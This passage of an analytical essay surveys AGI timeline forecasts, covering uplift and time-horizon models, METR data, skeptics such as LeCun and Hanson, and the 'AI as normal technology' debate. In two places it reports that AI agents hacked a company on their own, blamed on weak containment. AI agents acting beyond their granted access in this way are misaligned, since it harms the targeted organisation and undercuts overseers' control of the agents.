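Kokotajlo's median estimates were a multiplier of 2x today, a target of 20x, and a doubling time of five months for the part that AI adds. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. These estimates put the automated coder in May 2028.

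All three inputs are partly guesses. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo had a METR study that found only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4x. The target is based on the Project's full model, which gives 32x in the median case, but is lower because that model ignores that a company can use AI inefficiently and still get the coding done.

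The doubling time has the weakest support. Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling every two months. The authors lengthened that to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. But the surveys are hard to compare, because the earlier figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, although a constant exaggeration would affect the growth rate less than the level.

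Other plausible inputs give quite different dates, counting from mid-August 2026:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Target | Months to go | Automated coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| 1.7x | 10 months | 20x | 48 | August 2030 |

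The target has little effect on the date, because raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than one doubling. The doubling time matters most, because it multiplies the number of doublings needed. All five dates still fall before 2031. Starting from 2x, the doubling time would have to exceed 15 months to delay the automated coder beyond the end of 2031, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the assumption of steady doubling.

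A recent experiment gives some independent evidence that uplift is growing. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, and the organizers randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This was a pilot with one task. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model speeds up the work overall.

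### The full model and its dates

The full AI Futures Model uses three methods, called anchors, to estimate how much effective compute the automated coder would need.

- **Uplift.** They set today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model works out the rest. The doubling time shortens as AI takes over the last coding tasks.
- **Time horizon.** They choose the time horizon that an automated coder would need and extend METR's trend to it.
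- **Revenue.** They extend the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn.

Each author weights the three, and uplift gets the most weight. The time horizon is easier to measure, but nobody knows how long it needs to be. In April Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland's figure in an earlier version of the model was about 125 years. Going from one year to 125 takes seven more doublings, which adds more than two years to the forecast at the current pace.

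All three anchors gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. The reason is fairly weak, because the same person chose the inputs for each anchor. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have leaned toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's output beforehand.

The authors then adjusted the model's output by judgment. Lifland added time for unknown flaws in the model and for shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third author, cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these final forecasts for the automated coder:

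| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic made these dates obsolete. The authors calculated from it that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of progress reaching that speed by November had been less than 4%. Lifland moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

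Lifland and colleagues used several quick methods to check the new date. Extrapolating the recent growth in AI's "research taste," its skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the uplift employees report gives mid-2028. When they kept only the full model's runs that matched the 1.7x figure, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a slower pace in May.

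The superhuman researcher is a harder milestone than the automated coder, so the authors' medians for the coder should now be 2027 or earlier. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so their medians for it fall on either side of the end of 2027. In January, Kokotajlo's median was still the end of 2030.

That is a large shift for ten months, and much of it depends on one uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The authors also could not settle why their model had been wrong. When an outcome occurs that the model gave a 4% chance, that is a reason to doubt the model as well as to expect faster progress.

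These forecasts also depend on the Project's condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and that condition may not hold. The Indian Express reports that Amodei has called for a voluntary global slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have supported the call, though President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

### Objections and replies

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, points out that 50% success is a low bar and that METR has no data for 95% or 99%. The formula above gives a rough estimate of both. Mythos Preview's time horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80% imply that k is about 1. If the same curve held at higher success rates, its time horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%. That is a big drop for anyone who wants to leave an AI unsupervised, but it weakens the forecast less, because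 the 80% time horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% one, and the AI Futures Project already uses 80%.

Another objection, made by Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, is that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. A computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR lists these differences itself. If real work is harder by a constant factor, though, the trend is only delayed. A factor of 32 would delay it by five doublings, or 20 months.

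Naam argues that the factor is growing. In data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and 9 minutes long at Google. Extrapolations from test scores give figures 33 and 41 times as high. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured, since an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast as the skilled outsiders METR times. Allowing for the full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, close to the factor of two or three in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It is harder to explain why OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If that continues, the extrapolation fails. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle the question,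 but it is the most serious evidence against the trend so far, because it comes from the work that the forecasts are about.

The same data raise a problem for the uplift method. An engineer who hands over dozens of 15-minute tasks a day may work several times as fast even if the AI never manages a project alone. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog similarly argued that however much AI multiplies a programmer's output, the product is still zero when there are no programmers. An author replied that AI is gradually taking on more of the work and will eventually do all of it, so uplift shows how close AI is to that point.

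Whether that reply works depends on what the last few percent of the coding work involves. If AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, people would still do half the work at an uplift of 2x and 5% at 20x. A company would prefer to lose its engineers only if AI could do that 5% too, even if slowly. If the remaining work is similar to what AI already does, 20x is a sensible target. If it consists of deciding what to build and noticing when a project has gone wrong, uplift could pass 20x without AI becoming an automated coder.

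Some critics reject the assumption that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. Kokotajlo defends it with a simple model. Suppose an AI starts a task with a lead over a human, but the human improves the work more per hour. The AI's time horizon is the time the human takes to catch up, which equals the AI's initial lead divided by the difference in their hourly rates. With a lead of 12 points and a difference of 4 points an hour, the time horizon is 3 hours. If better AIs cut the difference to 3, 2 and 1, it grows to 4, 6 and 12 hours, and at zero it becomes infinite because the human never catches up.

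A physicist replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that no finite machine can have an infinite time horizon, and that both humans and AI get diminishing returns from extra time. Kokotajlo accepted the point about diminishing returns but said the result still holds. He also called it reasonable to assume plain exponential growth with a lower requirement. The physicist suggested that a time horizon of ten years of work at 80% success would certainly be superhuman. Reaching that from Mythos Preview's four hours would take just over 12 doublings, ending in spring 2030 if each took four months.

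The revenue anchor has fewer defenders. Readers objected that adoption and generous financing can raise sales without any gain in ability, or that competition can hold revenue down even when ability rises quickly. The authors concede that their method leaves out several causes of revenue growth.

Some of the disagreement among the forecasters comes from intuition. Asked why Kokotajlo's dates were earlier, Lifland named several inputs to the model, then wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that the biggest difference outside the model was probably "pure vibes". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents pointed to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

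## The case for a wait of ten years or more

Many researchers who have watched the same progress expect AGI to take at least another decade, though few of the best-known ones name a year. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, said in February 2026 that AGI was still years away. He called large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's leading AI systems, a dead end, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. In June he said that the following year would not bring "a country of geniuses in a data center," Amodei's phrase for powerful AI, as Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports. In a September lecture, after a summer of striking AI results in mathematics, he again said that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according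 to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was "still a decade away." He said this before the advances of 2026, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks now. Marcus wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* in March 2026 that predictions of imminent AGI had always been badly wrong, but he gave no year. The researcher Ege Erdil gave one of the few recent dates, a median of 2040 for full automation, in a November 2026 debate on Patel's podcast.

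The LEAP experts, with their median of 2050, also expect a long wait, and the panel's general expectations have been fairly stable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 74% of the panelists who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 moved by no more than one point on the ten-point scale of AI's importance, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists explained their caution in writing, attributing the rush to build data centers to a financial bubble.

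### Abilities that scale may not supply

The best-known argument for a long wait is that today's systems lack certain abilities that AGI needs, that larger versions of the same systems will not acquire them, and that finding a method that supplies them will take a decade or more.

One such ability is learning on the job. Patel (2025) pointed out that an employee gets better over months by making mistakes and learning a boss's preferences, while an LLM starts each session where it started the last one. Users can write it better instructions, but Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt and then writing notes for the next student. Claude 4 Opus could tidy Patel's podcast transcripts in 2025, but Patel still paid a person to do it, because the person improved. Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs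 would have disappeared.

Amodei answered that the gap probably doesn't matter, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. A model can learn from the material it is given during a session, which Amodei places between human short-term and long-term learning. But Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, said in May 2026 that the ability to learn from experience was still missing, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). Vinyals added that today's models would probably have looked like AGI seven years earlier.

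LeCun is mainly concerned with a different ability, which he calls a world model. A world model predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action. A system that has one can search for a series of actions to reach a goal, even in a situation it has never met. LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) why the method behind LLMs does not carry over easily. An LLM can give each possible next word a probability because the number of words is limited. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video. Anyone can predict that a pen balanced upright on a hand will fall, but not in which direction. LeCun instead proposes training a system to ignore the details it cannot predict and to predict the rest.

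LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in LeCun's startup, he estimates how much a four-year-old has seen:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibers × 1 byte per second ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

A young child has taken in about as much data through sight as there is in all the text used to train a large LLM, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read. The comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what the child saw a moment earlier, people born blind develop full human intelligence without any visual data, and developers already train their models on images as well as text.

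It is also hard to reconcile with a third supposed gap, in learning from few examples. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people." But if a child's visual data count as training, the child has had about as much training as the LLM. The argument for this gap then has to be that people learn each new skill quickly after all that training, while LLMs still need a great many examples.

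The performance of LLM agents casts some doubt on the premise about world models. LeCun said in February that agents cannot exist without predicting the consequences of their actions, and that LLMs cannot do this. Yet LLM agents now complete software tasks that take experts hours. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that in July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun blamed badly designed containment and said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. Even so, the agents had to work through a long series of steps. Either agents can manage without a world model, or LLMs have learned a partial model of how computers behave.

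The mathematical results weaken LeCun's case less. In February, before the most famous of them, he had already listed code, mathematics and law as fields where LLMs are strong, because reasoning in those fields consists largely of manipulating symbols. His claim about the physical world also still stands, and he often points out that no robot can do what a cat does. That claim matters a great deal for HLMI and much less for LEAP's definition, which leaves out physical work.

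Surveys give some support to the premise that scale won't be enough. In a 2025 survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Playtech reports that in the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 52.4% said a fundamental breakthrough was necessary, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so the lower figure in the second may not reflect a change in opinion. A respondent could also think that scale alone will fail but that a series of ordinary improvements will succeed.

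The premise about time is the weakest. LeCun has spent more than 15 years on systems that learn from video, and says the first ten were essentially a failure, which suggests how long a missing idea can take. But he also recalls that once researchers showed neural networks could improve speech recognition, nearly every phone was using them within 18 months. Sutskever guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Some of the researchers who answered Cybernews expect both a necessary breakthrough and AGI within five years. Someone can therefore agree that something is missing and still expect AGI soon.

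### Limits on computing power, money and data

The second argument is that AI has improved because developers have used more computing power every year, that this growth must slow, and that nothing else will fully make up for the slowdown. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Marcus compares the "scaling laws", which link computing power to performance, with Moore's Law, an observed trend that need not continue.

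Growth in chip capacity has already slowed. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to AI's ability. If so, the same gain in ability takes 15 months at sixfold annual growth, 30 months at 2.5-fold, and almost seven years at 1.4-fold.

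Electricity is another limit. In July 2025 Patel said in the Limitless Podcast episode *Dwarkesh Patel* that there would not be enough energy to keep multiplying training compute by four each year beyond 2028 to 2030. Four years of that growth would multiply computing power by 256. If chips did 40% more computing per watt each year, power use would still rise roughly 67-fold. The largest AI data center operating in September 2026 had an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Multiplying that by 67 gives about 63 gigawatts, or roughly an eighth of average electricity demand in the United States. A developer could spread the work over many sites, but this would not remove the need to generate that much power.

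Money may run out before AGI arrives. Marcus calls current spending "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias in November 2026, that AI companies' revenue had leveled off far below what their spending requires. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so revenue figures for the next few quarters will matter.

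The supply of data looks like less of a constraint. LeCun puts all public text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, so developers can't find ten times as much. But *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study, which Patel paid for, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In that study, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, mostly because researchers filtered text more carefully and generated more of it artificially. Developers can therefore keep improving the data even if they run out of new text.

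The main difficulty for the whole argument is that slower chip growth has not yet slowed AI progress. Measured ability rose faster in 2026 than before, partly because of better methods. Newer chips also suit AI agents better. Epoch AI estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) that capacity to run agents more than quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, though it expects that pace to slow.

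### What a slowdown does to a forecast

If computing power grows quickly until about 2030 and slowly afterwards, the chance of reaching AGI in any given year should fall too. Suppose a forecaster gives each year from 2027 through 2030 a 10% chance, provided AGI has not arrived already, and each later year 3%. The chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% chance that it has. For the median, the forecaster needs the number of further years n at which

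0.9⁴ × 0.97ⁿ = 0.5

The answer is 8.9 years, so the median falls in late 2039. Had the chance stayed at 10%, the median would have been mid-2033.

| Yearly chance after 2030 | 50% chance by | Chance by end of 2041 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Mid-2033 | 79% |
| 5% | Spring 2036 | 63% |
| 3% | Late 2039 | 53% |
| 1% | Early 2058 | 41% |

All four rows have the same 34% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The medians differ by almost 25 years only because the forecasts differ after 2030. Even in the 3% case, where the median is late 2039, the most likely single year is 2027.

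Updates to these forecasts can also look like backtracking. If 2030 ends without AGI, the median for the forecaster in the 3% row moves to 2053, nearly 14 years later than before, even though the forecaster's beliefs about how AI works have not changed.

Patel argued in 2025 that limits on chips, power and total economic output would keep training compute from growing as fast after 2030 as before, so AGI would become much less likely in each later year. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, but only a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. If the two milestones are about the same, which is debatable, the yearly chance of AGI after 2032 works out to a little under 3%.

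The weak point is the assumption that the yearly chance will fall. A forecaster who thinks AI will take over much of AI research before 2030 should expect better methods to make up for at least some of the lost growth in computing power. The yearly chance could then stay level or rise.

### The last few percent of tasks

The third argument is that AI can learn most of a job quickly but still take many years to learn the rest. Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla for about five years, told Patel that each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. Tesla gained two or three nines in those five years, or roughly one every two years. At that rate, a system that works 90% of the time would need another eight years to reach 99.999%.

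METR's curve also implies that each additional nine of reliability takes a fixed amount of time, but a shorter one. For Mythos Preview, the k in the time-horizon formula was about 1, so making failures ten times rarer on a task of a given length requires a time horizon about ten times as long, which is 3.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, each nine takes 13 months. The comparison favors AI, since a program can score METR's tasks and a failed attempt harms nobody. Still, gaining a nine every year instead of every two years would halve the wait.

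LeCun describes a related problem with breadth. Developers pay experts to write model answers to common questions, but the possible questions are unlimited, and covering them becomes absurdly expensive. On questions the experts haven't covered, a system that seemed brilliant may fail to grasp something basic. Whether this problem lasts depends on what Hanson calls the dimensionality of intelligence. If intelligence consists of a few general abilities, an AI that excels at mathematics and coding should pick up other work easily. If it is more like a library of separate skills, developers will have to work through them field by field. Hanson thinks the library is more likely, and suspects that smarter people mostly have better brain hardware for using it.

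The length of the delay this argument implies depends on how AGI is defined. HLMI requires AI to do every task, so its arrival depends on the hardest one. LEAP's definition allows AI to fail at a tenth of the desk tasks in each occupation, which excludes many of the hardest tasks. However, AI must meet that standard in all desk occupations, including those with little training data and no quick way to check the results.

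### Why Patel changed sides

Patel had made the argument about learning on the job for well over a year, including against Amodei in February 2026, but abandoned its conclusion that November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

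Mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the prize problem without being able to do either.

Patel also cited evidence from inside the companies. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI coding help most went from about $1,000 of it a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel also cited METR's report on Anthropic, but that can't have started the change, because it came out on 5 November and Patel was already saying "a couple years away" in an interview that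 Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) covered on 15 October. In the same interview, Patel described an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months but would not say why, which is evidence that nobody outside the company can assess.

In the later reply to objections, Patel says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't work as Patel's video editor. But Patel's view of how AI will get the missing abilities has changed. At the end of 2025, Patel found it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover how to create it. AI does best where a computer can check the answer, and Patel thinks much of AI research is like that. For example, a researcher can measure how well a new model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast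 it masters an unfamiliar video game. So AI could become an excellent AI researcher while remaining a poor video editor, and then make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

People who expect a long wait have several answers. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, wrote that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist, and that real advances tend to improve results on many of them at once. For example, the transformer, the design behind LLMs, was invented for translation but also works for images.

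Hanson doubts the evidence of acceleration. METR's result could be a one-time jump, or companies may have tuned their models to the measures or moved computing power to a kind of training that improves scores on them. Even if the speed-up is real, he sees large gains in little besides mathematics and coding. LeCun's exception for symbolic work raises the same objection, since success in mathematics would then be weak evidence about other jobs. Some skeptics have become less doubtful about mathematics itself. According to Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded a major bet about what AI could do in the field and now expects AI to manage the remaining kinds of research before very long.

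The skeptics' best reply uses Patel's own example. From GPT-3 to GPT-6, models kept improving on the measures that Patel wants automated researchers to use, but they still could not learn a video editor's job. If those measures don't capture learning on the job, repeating that much progress in a single year might only produce a model that is better at mathematics. Patel's forecast requires automated researchers to find something that human researchers, working with similar measures, have so far missed.

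## The view that an arrival date is the wrong thing to forecast

Patel, LeCun and Amodei disagree about when AGI will arrive, but all treat its arrival as the event to forecast. Some writers think AI will change the economy so gradually that no date will mark the turning point. Others think AGI already exists, so there is no arrival left to forecast.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because a better model changes little until companies turn it into products and other organizations rearrange their work around those products.

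### From method to adoption

Narayanan described the stages, using software engineering as the example, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026.

| Stage | What happens | Software engineering so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Researchers make models more capable | Rapid improvement |
| Applications | Companies build products on the models | Coding agents |
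| Early adoption | People learn to use the products | Programmers are replacing casual "vibe coding" with more careful methods |
| Adaptation | Firms, professions and laws reorganize | Barely begun |

Adaptation is the slow part. When electricity reached factories, owners tried replacing the steam engine with an electric power source, and it didn't work. The gains came when they realized they could bring electricity to wherever a machine needed it, and laid out the whole factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years, along with new labor laws and new ways of hiring and training workers. Narayanan thinks companies that expect AI agents to be "drop-in replacements" for employees are making the same mistake as the factory owners.

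On this view, a company's announcement that it has built AGI should change nobody's plans. In *AGI is not a milestone*, from May 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Once the bomb had exploded, it was obvious that it worked, and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. They also point out that whether a system meets OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, depends on the world as much as on the system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. No laboratory test can show whether a system meets this definition, so people could only recognize AGI in retrospect.

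This objection works well against OpenAI's definition but less well against narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project's automated coder milestone depends on whether one company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, which the company would presumably know. AI can also have effects without firms reorganizing to adopt it, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to do, so they could reply that the fault lay in the access the agents had. But capability still determines how much damage agents can do when they are mistakenly given too much access.

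### What they now concede

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while announcing a new research organization. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they criticize people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed. For instance, skeptics often point out that clinical trials will delay new cures however fast AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but think the next step is to ask how to make trials faster.

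Narayanan and Kapoor concede less than it seems when they accept fast progress. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they had already written that they expected slow effects even if capabilities advanced rapidly. They also wrote that a disappointing model shouldn't make their view more convincing, and that a breakthrough shouldn't make it less so. Their position is consistent, but it means that news about models can hardly ever count as evidence against it.

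Their tone has changed more on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. The 2025 guide described the field as "nowhere close" to it. By July 2026, Narayanan was calling recursive self-improvement achievable in the lab and defending the framework "unless and until" something like it breaks the pattern. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to measure progress toward it. They remain doubtful because AI does much better on tasks a computer can check than on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

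### Adoption so far

The adoption figures for 2026 mostly fit the theory. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that the share of companies seeing any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

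The McKinsey figure is weaker evidence than it looks because a firm that saved a little on customer emails counts the same as one that automated its whole accounts department. The share could therefore stay at 37% while the effect inside those firms multiplied.

Software is a better test because programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

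Narayanan's account of the job predicts a gap of about that size. An engineer decides what to build, writes the code, and then delivers it, which includes testing, maintenance and answering for the result. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. If AI makes that third s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, output grows by a factor of

1 / (2/3 + 1/(3s))

An increase of 180% makes s equal to 2.8, and the formula then gives 1.27, or 27% more software. The close match with 30% is probably partly luck, since 180% was the top of the range and measures activity rather than speed. Even if coding took no time, the formula would give only a 50% rise in output. If releases per engineer ever rise much more than that, AI has probably started to do the deciding and delivering too.

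AI companies' revenue is evidence against this. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), recalls that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even allowing for generous financing, customers rarely spend that much on a product unless they have found a use for it.

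Still, $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of the US economy, so it is compatible with slow diffusion, though continued growth at the recent pace would not be. Based on the AI Futures Project's figures, the leading company's revenue has grown roughly tenfold a year. If the companies' combined revenue grew at that rate, it would reach $10 trillion by July 2028, about a third of the current US economy. Either growth slows a great deal within two years, as Hanson thinks it already has, or AI is spreading far faster than electricity did.

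### AI that can do the whole job

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that electricity is a poor comparison for a technology that resembles a worker. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that because AI is general and in some ways humanlike, people can fit it into existing work almost as easily as a lawyer consults a paralegal. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this adoption happened without any formal decision by a hospital or law firm.

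Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated figures like these. When surveys found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, they pointed out that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

It also argues that the boldest adopters, rather than the average firm, set the pace. Its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and the military. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own models, so AI research would slow little even if hospitals took decades to adopt AI. This is a strong argument about how fast AI will improve, but it applies much less to jobs, most of which are with ordinary employers.

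Narayanan's evidence on jobs comes from professions where AI became good early. Machine translation approached human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. A decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but there are more of them now than there were then. In both professions, however, AI learned one task and people kept the rest of the job, so these cases can't show what happens once AI can do the rest too.

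Reliability may matter more than either side's historical examples. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, which a firm could then safely give it, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which would make it almost useless without supervision. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which included consistency and whether an agent could tell when it had failed, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

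This finding helps explain slow adoption, but it is somewhat at odds with the claim that the main obstacles lie outside the lab, because developers can train models to be more consistent. If unreliability is what holds firms back, AI may become reliable enough for many of them at around the same time, and a forecast of when would be very useful. Narayanan would reply that other obstacles would remain, such as laws that forbid some uses and unwritten professional knowledge that AI could learn only on the job.

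### Evidence both sides would accept

Slow adoption in 2026 can't settle the argument, because both sides predicted it. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Kapoor, Narayanan and three people who co-wrote *AI 2027* agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and does so faster and more cheaply. Test scores won't settle the argument either, since both sides thought AI could beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the near future and found none.

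At least one of their shared predictions already looks wrong. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in autumn 2026. Even if mathematics doesn't count as science, the result suggests that both camps expected too little of AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if strong AGI is developed and in use within a decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The *AI 2027* team thinks that within ten years AI will probably stop failing at simple errands, such as booking a flight on an ordinary website.

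Narayanan may have set an earlier test. According to a comment under the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said in an interview that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That deadline has almost passed, and Patel still can't use GPT-6 as a video editor.

The pair also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, because, they argued, good teams already come close to the limit of what anyone can predict. In spring 2025 professional forecasters led the best bots by 20 points per question in a Metaculus comparison. By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The pair would expect a tie if both groups had reached the same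 limit. A clear win for AI in 2027 would suggest that the limit is higher than they thought.

| Observation | Whose view it would damage | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong AGI in use by late 2035 | Kapoor and Narayanan | Not yet |
| AI automates open-ended AI research | Kapoor and Narayanan | Reviewers rejected the first papers |
| AI clearly beats expert teams at geopolitical forecasting | Kapoor and Narayanan | Tie on general forecasting questions |
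| AI still fails at simple errands in late 2035 | *AI 2027* authors | Too early to tell |

### The claim that AGI already exists

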